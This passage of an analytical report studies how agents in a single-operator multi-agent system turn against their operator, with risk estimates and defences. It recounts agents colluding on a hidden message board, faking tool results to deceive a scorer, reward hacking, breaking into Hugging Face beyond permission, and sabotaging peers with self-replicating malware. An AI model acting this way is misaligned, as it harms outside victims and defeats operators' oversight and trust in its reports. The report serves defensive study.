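Comparing an attack through the coding agent with deleting data also overstates the agent's usefulness to an insider, because a developer who wants to escape blame can personally write a subtle bug into the product and call it a mistake. Using the agent puts its name on the faulty change, but the edited prompt is a second piece of evidence that the developer's own bug would not have left.

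An insider could plausibly choose to act through an agent to avoid being traced, but the public cases do not show that insiders do this or that it protects them. xAI attributed the February change to an employee within days. It named nobody in May, but it may have known who was responsible.

### Changes that remain after the person leaves

When an employee leaves, the company closes their accounts but may keep every prompt they wrote. A bad instruction in the tester's prompt could therefore keep working as long as the prompt is in use. A fine-tuning engineer could leave a more durable backdoor that survives a successor's training on clean data, as Boisvert and colleagues' backdoors did.

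That result is good evidence that altered weights can keep their effect, but not that insiders exploit this. None of the incidents described here involved a change to an agent that outlasted the access of the person who made it. The two Grok changes were short-lived, but they were easy to notice because Grok's answers were public, and in February users could also read its prompt. Outsiders do not read the coding team's test reports, so a similar change there might last longer.

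Persistence alone doesn't defeat the redundancy argument either, because a departing developer can also leave harmful code in the product. Persistence matters most for people who can change prompts or training data but not the product. A planted change could give them access they never had and let them keep it after leaving.

### Review, separate duties and logs

Most of the controls against these insiders are ones software companies already use for code. The company needs to apply them to everything that can change an agent, including prompts, training data, weights, chat templates, message routes and tool permissions.

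After the May incident, xAI promised to add more checks on prompt changes, staff a monitoring team around the clock, and publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub. None of these measures requires special knowledge of how agents interact. But xAI already had a review process before the incident, and somebody got around it. The software company should therefore set its servers to reject any prompt that lacks a second person's recorded approval, instead of relying on employees to ask for one.

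Reviewers also need to see the prompt text that is actually running. After a later incident in which Grok produced antisemitic remarks, the software developer Simon Willison noticed that part of the prompt blamed for them had never appeared in xAI's public collection, which xAI updated by hand. The software company could avoid this gap by loading prompts only from the reviewed repository and automatically comparing the running copy with the approved one.

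A reviewer can check a prompt change well by reading it, but should ask for evidence when an instruction tells an agent to ignore something. The company should also test any change to the tester's prompt on code with known faults, including faults in the login system. For weights, the company has to rely more on separating duties. One engineer can prepare the training data, a second can check its origin and run the training, and a third can install the result. No one then controls the whole process from training data to working agent, although people who collude could still get around this.

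Logs help most with tracing a change. They should record who altered each component and which version handled each job, and the deployment staff should not be able to erase them. When someone who can change prompts, weights or code leaves, the company can review their recent changes as well as close their accounts. The logs also help if an outsider steals an employee's password, because the company can see which changes came from that employee's account.

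Developers also need to limit access to information, because someone who can read all of the coding team's prompts and logs can learn what the reviewer tends to miss, even without permission to change anything. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers want AI companies to control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly.

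Monitoring may catch an insider who practises an attack on the company's own system. Eykholt and colleagues tested three simple detectors that flag suspiciously similar queries to an image classifier. They caught 51% to 94% of attacks, depending on the detector, the model and the attack. That result may not carry over to language-model agents. The coding team's model is also open-weight, so an employee who has copied the prompts can practise at home, where the company's monitoring cannot detect it.

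Separating duties is hardest in a very small company, where one person may write the prompts, train the model and run the servers. That person could plant a malicious agent without anyone's approval, but could also change the product directly, so tampering with agents adds little to the danger. It adds more in a larger company that guards its code carefully but lets many people edit the prompts of agents that can change that code.

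## Agents that misbehave with no attacker

A model can act against its operator even if nobody has altered its weights, planted text for it to read or rewritten its prompt. Training may give it habits its developer did not want, and agents that are harmless alone may do damage together. Without an attacker, only the selection claim still applies, and it depends on whether the operator can recognise such tendencies in advance. In July 2026, OpenAI did not recognise them in time, although it had trained the models involved and ran every copy of them.

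### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that a system of AI agents had broken into the company's production systems, carrying out the attack from start to finish. Hugging Face did not know which model the agents were running on. Five days later, OpenAI said that they were running on its own models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

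OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. An agent passes a task by retrieving a piece of data, the flag, from a target program, and it is supposed to use one specified flaw to do so. Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag, which the test's designers had not intended.

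The fullest account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning text the models wrote as they worked.

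From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. But they could install software from a shared internal server, and agents used it to leave messages for one another. Some also exploited flaws in the server to reach the internet. The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

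Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents therefore collaborated on ways to deceive this scorer, although Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check. One agent with a large computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments. Others that had nearly used up their budgets agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own task but might yield information for the rest.

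The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs there that would reveal how the scoring worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day it found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and hundreds of agents joined the attack, about 700 in all. By OpenAI's count, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. According to a statement quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the customer content accessed consisted of five datasets, all apparently connected with cybersecurity tests.

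Agents also disrupted OpenAI's own systems. On 4 July, agents from an earlier run overloaded the shared server and put it out of service. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the server, and used it to regain administrator access and take control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. An alert that day started the investigation that led OpenAI to the Hugging Face attack.

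### What OpenAI could have known beforehand

OpenAI had seen signs of this behaviour for weeks. In May, an agent in training left a note on the shared server asking other agents to upload a file it lacked. More agents found the notes and added their own, and around 26 May an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board, but they advised letting the run continue. After the outage in July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but the people in charge of incident response did not yet understand the message board's significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings.

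When OpenAI reviewed its training records after the incident, it also found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the attack. Training had sometimes rewarded the cheating. For example, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the hidden copy and earned a positive score for submitting it. OpenAI had also trained its research model to persist with difficult tasks and to collaborate with other agents. These qualities are useful, but they also contributed to the attack.

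In hindsight, a developer with the training records could have recognised the tendency. The software company in the running example has no such records for the model it downloaded, so it could discover a similar tendency only by testing the model in a situation that provokes the behaviour, such as a task that cannot be done. No model had ever solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A company that tested its coding team only on solvable tasks could easily miss the problem.

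### Why the agents joined in

Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or records. OpenAI's report puts more weight on stealing answers. The two accounts overlap, since a record of another attempt could help with either aim.

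These percentages are rough. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and had no time to check its classifications carefully. They also found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reviewing. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they marked in the text any removal that was important to their conclusions.

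The evidence that agents recognised the attack as out of bounds is stronger. In transcripts published in August, agents often noted that they had permission to attack only the test program, which contradicts Fortune's (2026) July report that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent went on regardless, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined it. The investigators found one that refused to take part at all. A handful considered alerting a human, but none tried.

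The agents did hold back in some cases. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. An agent that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines left them running, though it continued the attack in other ways.

The 90% figure covers only agents that had already found the message board, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Most of the agents that found it had gone looking for a way to cheat. The figure therefore can't serve as an estimate of how many ordinary agents would join an attack if another agent invited them.

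### From a cyber test to a coding team

The software company can draw only limited conclusions from the incident. The agents' assigned task was to break into software, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that normally block such work. In a preliminary experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products. That is encouraging, but the figure is OpenAI's own, and the independent investigation did not cover safeguards. A company that hosts an open-weight model also has to write the prompt and build the surrounding software itself.

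The models were OpenAI's own. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without its usual protections.

The main victim was an outside organisation, whereas experiments on malicious agents usually measure damage to the team's own work. The takeover of OpenAI's research systems was closer to those experiments because the victim was the operator.

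The coding team is also much smaller. Its five agents have fixed message routes and don't get days to work on one problem. But OpenAI's agents had to invent a way to communicate, which was itself a sign that something was wrong. The coding team's agents are supposed to write to one another, so a message from the tester to the coder would not look odd to the company unless it read the contents.

A second case shows that the problem is not limited to OpenAI. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation describes an August 2026 disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute. During cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and copies of the model coordinated through public code repositories. Both cases come from cybersecurity tests, and neither shows how often agents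 misbehave during routine programming.

### Agents that go wrong together

Anderson argues that the OpenAI agents point to a danger in which a model behaves badly only in certain circumstances, but many copies meet those circumstances at once. A monitoring system designed to catch one bad agent among many good ones could then face a large group of agents misbehaving at the same time. Many discussions of dangerous AI instead describe a model that pursues a secret goal everywhere.

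He describes two ways this could happen. An idea or a habit could pass from agent to agent, or something in an environment that many agents share, such as a company's code repository, could cause them all to misbehave. The second can happen without any messages between agents. All five members of the coding team read the same repository and run on the same weights, so an unreasonable test there could lead the coder to fake a pass and the reviewer to accept it.

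If bad behaviour spreads through messages, the company can filter or restrict them. If every copy reaches the same conclusion independently, restricting messages achieves little, and the company has to change the situation or the model. The agents' harmless habit of using private mailboxes arose in both ways. Wijk and colleagues traced it to two agents that apparently invented it separately, about five hours apart, and a later one that copied what it had seen. Messages clearly mattered to the attack itself. The share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed on the board that it could read Hugging Face's files. This news may have changed what the agents were willing to do, or only given them a method they lacked.

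Anderson is cautious about how strong the spread was, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their peers' example may have justified what they were doing anyway. He also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which tested how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found the risk easy to mitigate at present. This is the most reassuring result on the subject for an operator. Anderson suggests it may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would take hold in a large group. That doubt is fair, but it isn't evidence that the mitigations would fail.

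He advises monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family. For the coding team, that would mean using a second model for at least the reviewer and losing some of the simplicity of a single backbone model. The gain in safety depends on how often both models fail on the same job, which the company would have to estimate.

### Harm with no hostile aim

Most harm that agents do to their operator will probably be more mundane than a cyberattack. In their analysis for the Gradient Institute, Reid and colleagues identify six ways a team of agents controlled by one organisation can fail even when each agent seems sound. The table applies them to the coding team.

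| Failure mode | How it arises | A possible case in the coding team |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | agents accept one agent's mistake and build on it | the researcher misreads a version number, and the coder writes for the wrong version |
| Communication failure | agents understand the same words differently | the tester calls a build "stable" because it did not crash, and the planner takes it as ready for customers |
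| Monoculture collapse | agents on the same model share its blind spots | the reviewer overlooks the kind of flaw that the coder tends to write |
| Conformity bias | agents reinforce a claim until it looks like a consensus | the reviewer drops a correct objection because the planner and the tester sound confident |
| Deficient theory of mind | agents misjudge what others know or will do | the researcher leaves out a security warning that it assumes the coder has seen |
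| Mixed motives | agents pursue separate targets that conflict | the coder, instructed to finish quickly, splits up a change so that each part is too small to need review |

The Gradient Institute's examples are also invented, so they show how each failure works but not how common it is. In one, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K. Three other agents then do their jobs properly using the false number. The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks.

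Another example looks much more like sabotage. One agent must keep products in stock, and another must limit the money tied up in unsold goods. The second starts delaying orders, so the first marks every order as critical. The second then demands a senior executive's approval for orders above $10,000, and the first splits its purchases into orders of $9,999. The first agent is following the goal the company gave it, though an auditor who saw only those orders might suspect fraud. Reid and colleagues call this kind of failure "failing competently", in contrast to failures caused by unreliable models.

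Anthropic produced a real version of this conflict in an experiment that Anderson describes. Its researchers put several Claude agents in one codebase with slightly different goals, such as converting the code to different programming languages. The agents tried to stop one another and shut one another down, and some resorted to sabotage with self-replicating malware. This experiment is closer to the coding team than the Hugging Face attack is, since the agents were doing ordinary programming for one operator, but Anthropic set up the conflict on purpose. The software company can reduce the danger by checking that its five sets of instructions don't conflict.

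Reid and colleagues rate a team with a central planner and specialised helpers as highly exposed to the first three failures in the table and less exposed to the other three. The company should therefore worry first about false information that goes unchecked and a reviewer that shares the coder's weaknesses.

### Misaligned or malicious?

Commentators on the Hugging Face attack disagreed about what to call it. OpenAI describes its models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Fortune reports that OpenAI had earlier said the models were not acting with malicious intent. Willison calls the event an "accidental cyberattack". SANS Internet Storm Center uses the term "Autonomous Attacker", in quotation marks, in its headline *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

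Part of the disagreement is about whose intent matters. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. That clears the company of malice, but it does not settle how to describe agents that knew they were exceeding their permission. Schneier, by contrast, asks why OpenAI faces no charges under US computer crime law, and compares the attack to the Morris Worm, an earlier experiment that escaped from the lab.

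In the broad sense of "malicious agent" used so far, OpenAI's agents were malicious. OpenAI wanted to measure whether its models could exploit particular flaws, and the agents tried to pass by other means, which would have made the measurement worthless. But this sense depends on who the operator is. In 2025, a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude agents for espionage by giving them harmless-looking pieces of the work. The group was the operator and the agents did what it wanted, so, oddly, they weren't malicious towards their operator even though the people directing them were malicious.

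Those who use the term narrowly reserve it for the instrument of a human adversary. GTG-1002's agents then qualify and OpenAI's do not.

If "malicious" is used broadly, the critics' objection fails as a general rule. OpenAI selected, trained and hosted its models and did not want a malicious one, yet hundreds of its agents worked against its purposes. But the incident is poor support for the standard experiment, in which one saboteur with fixed instructions works among honest agents, because OpenAI's agents misbehaved in large numbers, for a shared reason and in response to their situation. A researcher who cites the incident as motivation should therefore vary how many agents misbehave and test what happens when a task is impossible, instead of telling one agent to cause trouble.

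If "malicious" means only "controlled by an enemy", the critics are right that a single operator can have a system with no malicious agents. But agents that no enemy controls could still work against the operator, who could do without defences inside the team only if none of them would.

The narrow usage preserves a useful distinction. A misaligned agent usually does damage while pursuing another goal, so a defence designed for a determined adversary may be more than the company needs. But the company still shouldn't expect honest records. Although Wijk and colleagues found little sign that the agents were trying to hide from people, about 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked as small tests of a method for fooling the scorer. The coding team's logs should therefore come from software that the agents cannot alter, even if the company has no enemies.

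The company can also remove some causes of misalignment, though it can't remove an attacker's motives. It can check that tasks are possible before assigning them, limit how long an agent keeps trying, and let agents answer "this cannot be done". An agent that is cheating only because it is stuck might take that option, although a saboteur would ignore it.

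## Estimating the risk and choosing defences for one system

To decide how much attention malicious agents deserve, an operator can estimate the expected loss from each route separately and add up the results for a year:

R = Σ pᵣ × hᵣ × Lᵣ

For each route r, pᵣ is the probability that the route produces a malicious agent during the year, hᵣ is the probability that this agent causes harm, and Lᵣ is the average loss when it does. Hostile text can reach a team many times in a year, so for that route pᵣ should be the expected number of times it produces a malicious agent. If one incident involves two routes, as when an employee installs a backdoored model, the operator should count it under only one.

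### A worked example

Every input in this table for the coding team is invented.

| Route | p, per year | h | L | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised model files | 0.1% | 50% | $2,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Hostile text | 20% | 10% | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Insider | 0.5% | 40% | $1,000,000 | $2,000 |
| Misbehaviour with no attacker | 30% | 10% | $100,000 | $3,000 |
| All routes | | | | $16,000 |

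With these inputs, hostile text makes up most of the risk, but the ranking depends heavily on the company's guesses. If it had guessed 1% for compromised files instead of 0.1%, that route would also cost $10,000 a year.

The company can often decide without settling such guesses. Suppose that restricting what the tester may run costs $2,000 a year and lowers h for hostile text from 10% to 2%. The expected yearly saving is p × 8% × $500,000, or p × $40,000, so the restriction pays for itself if p is above 5%. The company then only has to judge whether the chance of a hostile page reaching its agents in a year is higher than 5%.

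An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. Compromised files add only $1,000 to the total, but a $2,000,000 loss might bankrupt a small company, so it could be sensible for the company to spend more than $1,000 a year to avoid it.

Because of the critics' access claim, when the company works out what a defence is worth, it should count only the part of the insider row that covers people who gain a power through the agents, such as those who can edit prompts but not code.

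### Which terms have data

The company knows most about L. It can look up what past outages cost and list what each agent is able to reach.

The published experiments give some evidence about h, but most used staged attacks and many used models that are now old. The company can get a better figure by testing its own team. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends injecting faults where agents hand over work and checking whether the whole system contains them. The company could plant 100 false test reports and count how many flawed changes reach the product. Even if none did, the true rate could be as high as 3%, because at that rate about one in 20 such tests would show no failures. An attacker who adapts to the team could also succeed more often than the planted reports.

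The figures for p are mostly guesses. Repository scans give only a rough base rate for compromised files, and only a few cases of insiders altering a deployed model's instructions are publicly known. The company can count the outside pages its researcher opens, but it can't tell how many are hostile. Its tests for unprompted misbehaviour may not include the situation that provokes it.

Reid and colleagues point out that incident databases record harms only once they are public, and that concern for reputation keeps many failures private. The lack of reported cases in single-operator teams is therefore only weak evidence that p is low.

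### One model in every role

A sum over routes treats the team as a unit, but defences that rely on agents checking one another depend on how many agents go wrong together. Suppose the company has all five agents vote on whether a change is safe, and each has an independent 1% chance of being malicious. The probability that at least one is malicious is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

An attacker who wants to decide the vote needs three of the five. The probability of three or more malicious agents is

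10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.001%

Suppose instead that all five agents run on one backbone model, which has a 1% chance of being compromised, and that the compromise affects all of them. The attacker then has a 1% chance of controlling the majority, about 1,000 times the previous chance.

The arithmetic partly supports the critics' selection claim. Using one shared model lowers the chance that the team contains any malicious agent from 4.9% to 1%, so it would be the safer choice if a single bad agent could do all the damage. But sharing a model also removes nearly all the protection that voting was meant to provide.

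Real systems fall between these cases. A backdoor in a shared model leaves the other votes sound if its trigger reaches only the tester, and agents on different models may still share an administrator. Even if only a tenth of each agent's 1% risk comes from a common cause and the rest is independent, the chance of a compromised majority is about 0.1%, which is 100 times what it would be if all the risk were independent.

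The coding team doesn't normally vote, but the same problem affects its reviewer. If the coder and reviewer each have an independent 1% chance of being malicious, the chance that both are malicious is 0.01%. If they share weights that have a 1% chance of being compromised, that chance rises to 1%.

### The Byzantine bound

Research on distributed systems has a standard limit on how many bad members a group can tolerate. If the members must agree by exchanging messages, and f of them may behave arbitrarily, the group needs

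n ≥ 3f + 1

members in total. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which applies this research to language models, credits the bound to Lamport and colleagues' paper on the Byzantine generals.

When messages can be delayed, a group of n agents can tolerate f malicious ones only if n > 3f. The group must be able to decide after hearing from n − f agents, because the f malicious ones may never answer. But the silent agents may instead be honest and slow, so f of the replies received may still be false. That leaves n − 2f honest replies, which outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f > f, or n > 3f. A team of five can therefore tolerate one malicious agent, and a team needs seven agents to tolerate two.

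A single operator can sometimes manage with fewer agents, because an ordinary program can count the votes. If f agents are malicious, a total of 2f + 1 is then enough, provided that the sound agents all reach the right answer. For example, three sound agents outvote two malicious ones. *The Six Sigma Agent* also arrives at 2f + 1, but by treating model errors as crash faults, meaning that the agents may fail but are not adversaries. The analogy is loose, because a crashed machine casts no vote, whereas a mistaken agent votes for the wrong answer.

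Both formulas require an upper limit on f, and a shared cause of failure removes that limit. If the weights are compromised and the trigger reaches every agent, f equals n. Adding more copies of the same model doesn't help, because they are compromised too. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for having groups of models certify decisions, calls the independence assumption unsafe for language models for this reason. A weakness in a shared prompt or in the training data can make several models fail in the same way, even without an attacker.

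The seven-agent groups in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* withstood six malicious members, although the formula allows only two. The results are compatible because the formula gives the number of malicious members a group is guaranteed to withstand however they behave, while the experiment tested particular attackers on easy questions.

### Defences that work whatever the cause

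Since p is mostly guesswork, a defence that works against several routes is a safer choice than one that blocks a single route. This table compares the main options for the coding team.

| Defence | Model files | Hostile text | Insider | No attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | catch later tampering | no effect | catch swapped files | no effect |
| Filters on incoming text | little effect | catch some attacks | little effect | little effect |
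| Least privilege | limits damage | limits damage | limits damage, unless the person sets permissions | limits damage |
| Restricted call paths | limit damage | limit damage | limit damage, unless the person sets the paths | limit damage |
| Checks by ordinary software | catch false reports | catch false reports | catch false reports, unless the person controls the software | catch false reports |
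| Reviewer on a second model | catches some flaws | may read the same hostile text | catches some flaws | catches some flaws |

*Least privilege* means giving each agent only the permissions its job requires. The tester can run code in an isolated environment with no network connection, and the coder can propose a change but not release it. These limits hold whether the agent is backdoored, hijacked or confused.

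These measures are not enough if one agent can borrow another's permissions, as in the hijacking attack by Triedman and colleagues. The company must also restrict the *call paths*, the ways one agent can make another act. It could let the planner ask the tester to run the approved test suite on a numbered version of the code, and have the wrapper reject any other request. A false error notice could still fool the planner, but the planner could not order the attacker's file to run.

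Reid and colleagues recommend that each delegation pass on narrower authority than the sender holds, and that the system check authorisation again at every privileged action, since a message from another agent doesn't prove that anyone approved the request. They also recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing free text. This leaves less room to hide instructions, but a malicious testing agent can still enter "passed" where it should enter "failed".

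An independent check deals with that false entry. The best check here is for the planner's software to read the result directly from the program that ran the tests, which requires no language model. If a check requires judgement, such as deciding whether a design is sound, the company needs a person or another model. The high recovery rates for the Challenger, the Inspector and the defences in *Among Us* all depended on some agents still working properly.

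### How much a second model helps

Running the reviewer on a different underlying model restores some of that independence. If each model has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are falls to 0.01%, while the chance that at least one is rises to about 2%. This is worthwhile if the second model only checks work, but less so if it also gets powerful tools.

Different models still make some of the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models by Kim and others, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* names shared training sources as one possible cause. It proposes measuring how much validators' errors overlap on each kind of task and choosing the group of validators accordingly.

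The company can do a simple version of this with code that contains known faults. Suppose each model misses 10% of them. If the misses were independent, 1% of the faults would get past both models. If the company finds that 6% get past both, the second model catches only four of every ten faults that the first misses.

A case from 2025 shows that using models from different companies does not always stop an error from spreading. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When asked to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. According to Reid and colleagues, four agents searched for the list for four days while people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Requiring every shared file to record its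 source would have been more useful than adding a model from another company.

### The layout has no safe default

Splitting work among specialists can also make a team easier to misuse. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested harmful requests on a single agent and on teams of four specialists, all running on GPT-4o. In the star layout, a central orchestrator passes work to the specialists. In the chain, each agent hands its output to the next, and in the mesh, agents write to one another freely. The table shows the share of harmful tasks each arrangement completed.

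| Layout | Browser tasks | Code generation | Desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star was the riskiest layout for browser tasks but the least risky team for the other two types of task. The desktop figures are the least certain, because they come from only 44 harmful tasks and the single agent and the star differ by two tasks. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the results depend on how much of the request each agent sees. An agent told only to click a button is unlikely to recognise the purpose behind it.

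On browser tasks, dividing the tools between two specialists raised the harmful completion rate from 10% to 38%. Success on legitimate tasks also rose slightly, from 92.9% to 95.2%, so a developer who tested only legitimate tasks would not have noticed the added risk.

The attacker in this study is a user who types a harmful request, and none of the agents is malicious. The company therefore can't use the results to decide which layout best contains a malicious tester. The results are still a reason not to copy a layout just because it did well elsewhere, and the study's code-generation chain, which ran from design through coding and review to testing, resembles the coding team's sequence of work. The choice of model may matter more than the layout. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement and none of the code-generation tasks. Qwen3-VL, an open-weight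 model, went from 9% as a single agent to 40% with two specialists.

### The price of suspicion

Defences can make agents less useful to one another. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. They sent one agent a message designed to make the team mix chemicals that would explode, and agents spread the message by passing on their own versions of it.

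The researchers tried four defences. Two were instructions in every agent's prompt. One told the agent to beware of suspicious messages, and the other also told it to act against their spread. The other two were "vaccines", false memories of having safely handled a malicious message by refusing it and, in one version, also warning other agents. The researchers measured cooperation separately by giving agents odd but harmless requests. The results are averages over five OpenAI models, all now superseded.

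| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to be wary | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to resist actively | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Memory of resisting actively | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made models much less willing to accept harmless requests, while the false memories had no such effect that the test could detect, so the "tax" in the title applies to some defences and not to security in general. These results are averages, and individual models differed widely. With an instruction to resist actively, one version of GPT-4o avoided the explosion in every run, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 16.7%. The same instruction made GPT-3.5 less safe, lowering its share of explosion-free runs from 86.1% to 66.7%.

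Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a proxy for working well together. An agent that questions a strange order may be doing its job. Still, a company that had measured only the explosions might have chosen an instruction that made its agents refuse legitimate work. A company should rerun its ordinary tasks after adding any defence, including restrictions on permissions and call paths, which this study didn't test. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) warn in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* that filters that clean or rewrite messages may also remove context the receiving agent needs.

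### What official guidance asks of a single operator

The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute comes closest to official advice on this case. They wrote it for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it in August without committing the government to any course of action. One chapter covers systems in which one organisation governs every agent. It lists possible controls for each failure, and the operator must choose among them by weighing likelihood, severity and cost.

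Its first suggestion for limiting the spread of errors is to ask whether the task needs an autonomous agent, since a fixed sequence of model calls may be enough. Most organisations have apparently reached a similar view. The institute found in its consultations with industry that deliberate coordination between agents was rare as of mid-2026, with coding tools the main exception.

According to the report, operators should also not be too quick to assume that they belong in the single-operator category. A service built for human customers gains an outside agent as soon as a customer uses one to communicate with it. If the software company let customers file requests directly with its planner, some of those requests might come from agents that the company neither chose nor controls.

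Cybersecurity agencies give broader advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to assess how agentic risk scenarios might affect their operations. It also suggests they consider lower-risk ways of handling repetitive tasks, including dropping those of little value. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the guide also recommends building in security from the start and beginning with lower-risk tasks.

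OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, treats malicious agents as a standard concern. Its top ten for agentic applications (OWASP, 2025) includes insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents, and says these "are not theoretical risks". Its example of a rogue agent is an incident at Replit, where a coding agent deleted a production database. This shows that an operator's own agent can do serious damage, but the incident involved no hostile member of a team, and p can't be estimated from a list of incidents.

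OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the foundation's catalogue of threats to multi-agent systems. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt reviewed its coverage and found that it models deception by compromised or spoofed agents but omits other dangers. Two of these omissions concern a single operator. A checking agent may inherit permission to execute work, which would let the company's reviewer release the code it was supposed to judge. Agents built on the same open weights may also share a backdoor that lets them coordinate secretly. The permissions problem is easy to check for today, while secret coordination is a risk the two researchers anticipate, without a known case.

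### When an operator can leave the threat aside

Some operators can reasonably do without special defences against malicious agents. Four conditions justify this, each by lowering a different part of the risk estimate.

- No agent reads text that outsiders can influence, which brings p for hostile text close to zero.
- The agents have few privileges, so L is small even if every one of them turns malicious.
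- The operator has verified that the weights and chat template are the publisher's own, which lowers p for compromised files, though it can't exclude a fault that the publisher missed.
- Someone competent reviews the output before it has any effect, which lowers h on every route.

A team of agents might summarise a company's own archived design documents with no network connection, while an engineer compares each summary with the original. Suppose all the routes together have a 10% chance of producing a malicious agent in a year, a fifth of those cases cause harm, and the harm costs $5,000. The expected loss is then $100 a year, which might be less than the cost of an hour spent discussing Byzantine agents.

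Because the terms multiply, meeting one condition well can partly make up for meeting another poorly. For example, an agent that can only suggest titles for internal memos needs little protection from hostile text. Review is the condition most likely to fail without anyone noticing. Reid and colleagues describe how people who face a stream of approval requests come to trust the system and stop looking closely. They advise capping each reviewer's workload and inserting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

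The coding team doesn't qualify because its researcher reads the open web, its tester runs programs, and its reviewer is another copy of the model that wrote the code. The company could get much closer to qualifying by limiting the researcher to a saved copy of trusted documentation, running the tester without a network connection, and requiring a person to approve every release. It should redo the estimate before reconnecting the researcher to the web or letting small changes go out without approval.

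## How reviewers judge the motivation of attack papers

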